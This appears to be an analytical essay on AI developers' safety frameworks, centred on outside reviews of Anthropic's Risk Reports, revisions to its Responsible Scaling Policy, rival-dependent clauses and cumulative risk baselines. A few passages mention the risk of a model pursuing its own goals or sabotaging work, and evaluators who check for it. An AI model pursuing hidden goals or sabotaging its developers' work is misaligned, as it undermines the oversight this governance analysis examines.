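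Experts can also misjudge much simpler questions, even when they have no conflict of interest. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but two did so the first time the institute used it. AISI knew the network in detail and had no reason to flatter OpenAI. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

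### Checking a convenient estimate

A company that wants a low estimate so that it can release a model can easily produce one. In the example above, it could halve its figure for each of the three uncertain steps, which would cut the total to an eighth. If every new figure still lay between 5% and 50%, no outsider could call any of them false.

One remedy is to have somebody else make a second estimate and publish both. Suppose the company puts the chance of a successful attack at 1 in 5,000 and a government institute puts it at 1 in 100. They may disagree only about the safeguards, which the company thinks 1% of attackers can beat and the institute thinks 50% can. They could then hire skilled attackers to test the safeguards. If they had only overall ratings of "low" and "moderate", they wouldn't know which step to test.

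Koessler and colleagues' proposal to give each step to a different expert fits well with this. It would work even better if the experts didn't know what total would keep the company under its limit. A network defence specialist who knows only the question about defenders can't easily adjust the answer so that a launch can go ahead.

A safety case lets critics challenge the company's whole argument in the same way. This is useful even when nobody can give a sensible probability, but only if the critics see the evidence and the company has to respond.

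### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In spring 2026 an outside group, METR, challenged one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates the main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agrees. METR accepted that the risk from automated research was "very low", despite finding Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

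The crucial question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who believed the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who believed it was 1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

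Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on the worrying answers would leave uncorrected any of the other 11 that were too optimistic. One of the five also turned out never to have directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement.

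METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. A model could speed up research dangerously without doing all of it, for example by running every experiment while people still chose the direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that users had automated an important field of research. Some of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

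### What the reviewers may see and publish

METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of research. In a 2025 pilot review, METR also received written answers and interviewed key employees. The reviewer still depends on what the company hands over. Even a careful reader who can find the weak arguments in a report can't easily find a risk left out of it, such as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters being off on contractors' platforms.

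Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's whole review. The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, and because the process was a pilot, Anthropic had this veto as well as the right to remove sensitive details. It used neither. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report. This gave some protection, because the public would have known if the review was missing, but they would not have known what it said. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

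The current version of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets better terms for a full external review:

- Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
- Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.
- They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.
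- They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any of them affect a disagreement.

In its spring review, METR had no specific redactions to assess and did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the supporting evidence private.

Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusion. This review is the most important outside check, but if Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, perhaps on the basis of another weak survey, it would have no duty to arrange one.

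The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting an external review at any time. It must also approve the reviewers. But the trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so they have to notice any problem after executives have made the decision. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and any of them can raise concerns anonymously.

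Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. The review could confirm that a report appeared on time and went to the right people, but not that the risk was low.

Money can compromise reviewers even when their contract lets them speak freely. Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and bars the individuals involved from having close personal relationships with its staff. It also advises against using teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but doesn't rule out paying reviewers a fee. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That much money can fund investigations no developer has asked for, though outsiders also need to know who the funders are.

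### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewing a report every few months is a slow way to catch problems at a company that trains models continuously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

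Having an outside reviewer work alongside a developer's staff could fix the main weakness of a document review. The reviewer can ask which filters are running on an internal platform, watch a capability test rather than rely on a summary of it, and see whether a team repeats a test after a bad result and keeps only the better score.

Amodei compares embedding evaluators in AI companies to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, while embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to have them. The evaluators may also come to depend on the goodwill of people they see every day. Their value to the public depends on what they are allowed to report, to whom, and whether the company can end the arrangement after a critical finding.

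Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since every outside account gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a much more attractive target. A company can reasonably require better security from an evaluator before granting access, but it could also use security as an excuse to show less.

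Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, either to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The developer doesn't choose the experts and can't veto their findings. The experts could tell the Commission whether a model had reached one of the developer's risk tiers, but the developer would still have written those tiers.

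## What is left of accountability when a company can change its threshold?

A developer that writes its own threshold can usually rewrite it. Some changes are necessary because tests go out of date and a limit meant for one generation of models may make no sense for the next. But if a company can move the limit whenever a model comes close to it, outsiders can hold the company to very little. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study because it is the oldest of these frameworks and Anthropic published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a record of the changes.

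### From a promise to a plan

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next AI Safety Level in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

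The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

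The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that most of the larger revisions loosened the policy in some places and tightened it in others.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three; no fixed safety buffer; wider exception for rivals' conduct | Anthropic must make a positive case that a model is far enough below a threshold; new threshold for AI research |
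| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; higher safety tiers gone | Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
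| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower test for AI that speeds up AI research; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff, not all regular staff | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic gave a plausible reason for nearly every change, but in two cases it relaxed a rule after failing to meet it. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it doubled the interval because rushed tests were worse. It had also failed to design its tests in one field around the required safety buffer, and it dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet calculate one with confidence.

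Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic also turned protecting model weights against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of threats, and Williams and Freund could find no explanation.

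Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and the anonymous channel for staff to report violations. Besides the Risk Reports, it added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable". It says these goals are not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. It also began to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

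The rewrite removed one threshold just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that compressed two years of progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the old threshold would have required it to show.

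### The case for changing the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, it says, companies with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, made the same case in February, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

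This argument depends on how much more risk rivals' models would add if Anthropic paused. Suppose Anthropic's models add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 1.2, for a total of 1.6. A pause removes Anthropic's 0.4, so it lowers the total unless the rivals' share grows by a third or more because nobody is developing safeguards for them to copy. Anthropic doesn't estimate this effect in the policy, so readers have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

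Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argues that rigid promises distort judgement, because staff feel pressure not to say that a threshold has been crossed when doing so could stop the company's work. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best where its goals were hard but reachable. The requirement to resist jailbreaks got many teams at Anthropic working together, while the security that the higher tiers implied was so far off that it gave people little to work towards.

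A company would also need to know when to pause, and Anthropic found that its tests didn't make this clear. In biology, the tests could neither rule out a serious risk nor prove one. A company that paused because of such evidence might not persuade any others to do the same.

In October 2026 Amodei defended the new version as necessary flexibility, replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed it among Anthropic's failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and so probably lost much of a several-month lead. Anthropic chose that delay, but nobody outside the company could have required it.

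### The case against

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its old promises, and credits it for doing so before it had to break them. But Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on those promises when making important decisions, and that trust between companies and governments will now be harder to build. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka supports dropping the policy but also wants Anthropic held accountable for having made the promises.

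Amodei provides some evidence that people rely on such commitments. He wrote in November that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Nobody knows how many had the pause in mind, but an engineer who turned down another job because of it can't take that job now.

Anthropic can answer that the exception was always in the policy. Williams and Freund agree that this made every commitment conditional, but add that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz also sees a real difference between the old exception and the new policy. The exception applied when a rival had crossed a line first, or was about to, so that any extra risk from Anthropic would be small, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross first.

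Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They became more positive after considering what Anthropic could realistically have done instead:

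- It could have kept the promise and paused, at the price of falling behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small.
- It could drop the promise, say why, and add other measures.

Williams and Freund prefer the last of these. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think the public lost less than it seemed to. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company, and the roadmap, which makes Anthropic's progress easier to track. No existing safeguard got weaker. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such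 as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

Their argument is convincing about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about reliance. A company can be right to withdraw a promise and still owe something to the people who acted on it, and the policy doesn't provide for that. The only penalty is that people may trust Anthropic's next promise a little less.

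### The first crossing under the new rules

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects, if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. Anthropic based its finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done.

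This supports Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic did not have to pause if it crossed the threshold, and it announced a crossing before it had firm proof of one. However, it did so in a prospectus for its sale of shares, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face serious legal trouble. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

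Declaring that the threshold had been crossed also required little of Anthropic. At this threshold, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had already declared the jailbreak goal complete in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That page preserves the original wording and target date of each old goal, so readers can at least compare the result with Anthropic's first promise.

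The plan also includes Risk Reports with outside review. But Anthropic's firm duty to arrange a full review applies only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. It is unclear whether the duty applies when a crossing is based on models that don't exist yet.

Anthropic had also been changing the definition of the threshold. In April it clarified that the threshold meant double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to catch progress that keeps accelerating.

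The July wording took effect on the 8th, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but said Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by the cut-off date. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When a result is this close to the limit of 2, a small change in the definition can decide whether the threshold has been crossed, though there is no sign that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular answer.

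Anthropic then delayed training its next model from November to January, and it will extend the delay if it judges in January that its safety work is still insufficient, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new top model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei presented both steps as voluntary.

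The policy may soon change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering updating the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other companies' frameworks also let them relax their safeguards if rivals are careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most detailed conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

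Because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the developer with the weakest safeguards would still set the minimum for everyone else. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of jailbreaks and a careless rival's stop 80%, OpenAI could in principle fall to 81%.

Google DeepMind was much vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework. It said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but did not say how it would decide or whether it would tell anyone. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording, which excludes help that attackers could get elsewhere, has a similar effect.

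Anthropic has turned the clause around. It now starts from a lower level of protection and promises to do more in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model over the automated research threshold, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
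| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. In that situation, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so neither promise to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. It also concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

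### Fixed and moving baselines

A company can also accept more risk without rewriting its threshold if it measures each model against a baseline that keeps changing. TuttoTech reports that some observers fear risk will rise gradually under Anthropic's new approach, with no single point at which an alarm goes off.

A fixed baseline compares every model with the same moment in the past. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's governance framework similarly uses the tools of 2021. A moving baseline compares a model with whatever is available now, including the company's previous model and its competitors' products.

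Suppose a company allows each release to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.5 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.4 points to the risk from earlier models.

| Release | Added by this release | Total since the start | Limit of 0.5 on a moving baseline | Limit of 0.5 on a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | Pass | Fail |
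| Eighth | 0.4 points | About 3.2 points | Pass | Fail |

All eight releases pass on the moving baseline, although together they add more than six times the limit of 0.5. On the fixed baseline, the company would have to stop at its second release under the same limit. If a company publishes only the figure 0.5, nobody can tell which baseline it is using.

Every release might eventually fail against a fixed baseline, because by 2030 almost any model will be far more helpful to criminals than the best one of 2023. That includes releases that make no difference because criminals already have something equally good. A developer could reasonably use both a moving baseline, to see whether holding back one model would achieve anything, and a fixed one, to see how much danger has built up.

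Policy revisions can add up in the same way. Anthropic's changelog compares each version only with the one before. The change from 2.1 to 2.2 was little more than an amended footnote about insiders, but comparing version 3.4 with version 1.0 shows that the commitment to pause is gone. With almost no extra work, a company could publish two comparisons with each revision, one with the previous version and one with the first.

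### A limit on the total

The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit. The company in the example might cap the total risk added by all its available models at 1 point above the 2023 baseline. Its first two releases bring the total to 0.8. The third would raise it to 1.2, so the company must first reduce the risk from the models it has already released. If better filters halve that risk to 0.4, it can release the third model.

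Withdrawing an old model may also make room under the risk threshold, but only if its replacement doesn't offer attackers the same help. A company that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw it.

Such a limit is much harder to apply across several companies. If five companies each made eight releases like these, the total would be 16 points by simple addition, but it could stay near 3.2 if all the models gave an attacker the same help, because five such models may be hardly more dangerous than one. Nobody could say how much of the risk came from each company, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

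Somebody would also have to divide up the allowance. If the industry could add 1 point in total, first come, first served, companies would hurry to release models before the allowance ran out. Equal shares would give each of the five companies 0.2 points, too little for even one of these models. Selling shares would favour the richest developers. A developer in a country that ignored the scheme could use up the whole allowance.

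A single company could still make a start by publishing the total for its own models, measured from a fixed date, in every risk report. That wouldn't control the industry's risk, but readers would see the total rise from 0.4 to 3.2.

### Rules for changing a threshold

Banning revisions would do harm, because some thresholds turn out to be badly designed and companies sometimes need to tighten them quickly. Rules on how companies revise their thresholds can prevent the worst abuses.

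The weakest rule only requires a company to explain the change publicly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law doesn't let anyone reject a poor justification, and the company can apply a change before publishing it. Anthropic goes slightly further in its own policy, where it promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

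SB 53's duty also applies only to the framework a company adopts to comply with the law. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps a separate document for this purpose, so it could probably rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy again without having to explain the change to California. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance document contains nothing binding on models used inside the company.

A notice period would preserve more accountability. If a looser threshold took effect only 60 days after publication, employees, customers and regulators could object while there was still time to change it. A company could also agree not to apply looser rules to a model it has already begun testing, which would remove much of the temptation to loosen a threshold for a particular launch. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

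Requiring a board or trust to approve a change to a threshold makes someone other than the chief executive answer for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has no veto over revisions, but it must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on its share of the risk being small. Anthropic therefore needs the trust's approval to use that argument once, but not to rewrite the policy that governs it. Giving the trust a veto over looser thresholds would correct this. The veto matters more now that the company has sold shares to the public, because it warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less constrained competitors.

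Consent from outside the company would be the strongest protection. An independent body could approve or refuse any looser threshold, using the same confidential evidence that the board sees. This would be slow, and a cautious body might keep a bad rule in place for too long. None of the changes to Anthropic's policy needed such consent. Amodei's proposals for federal law would require some of it. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. A company could still rewrite its own policy under such a law but could not shorten the wait.
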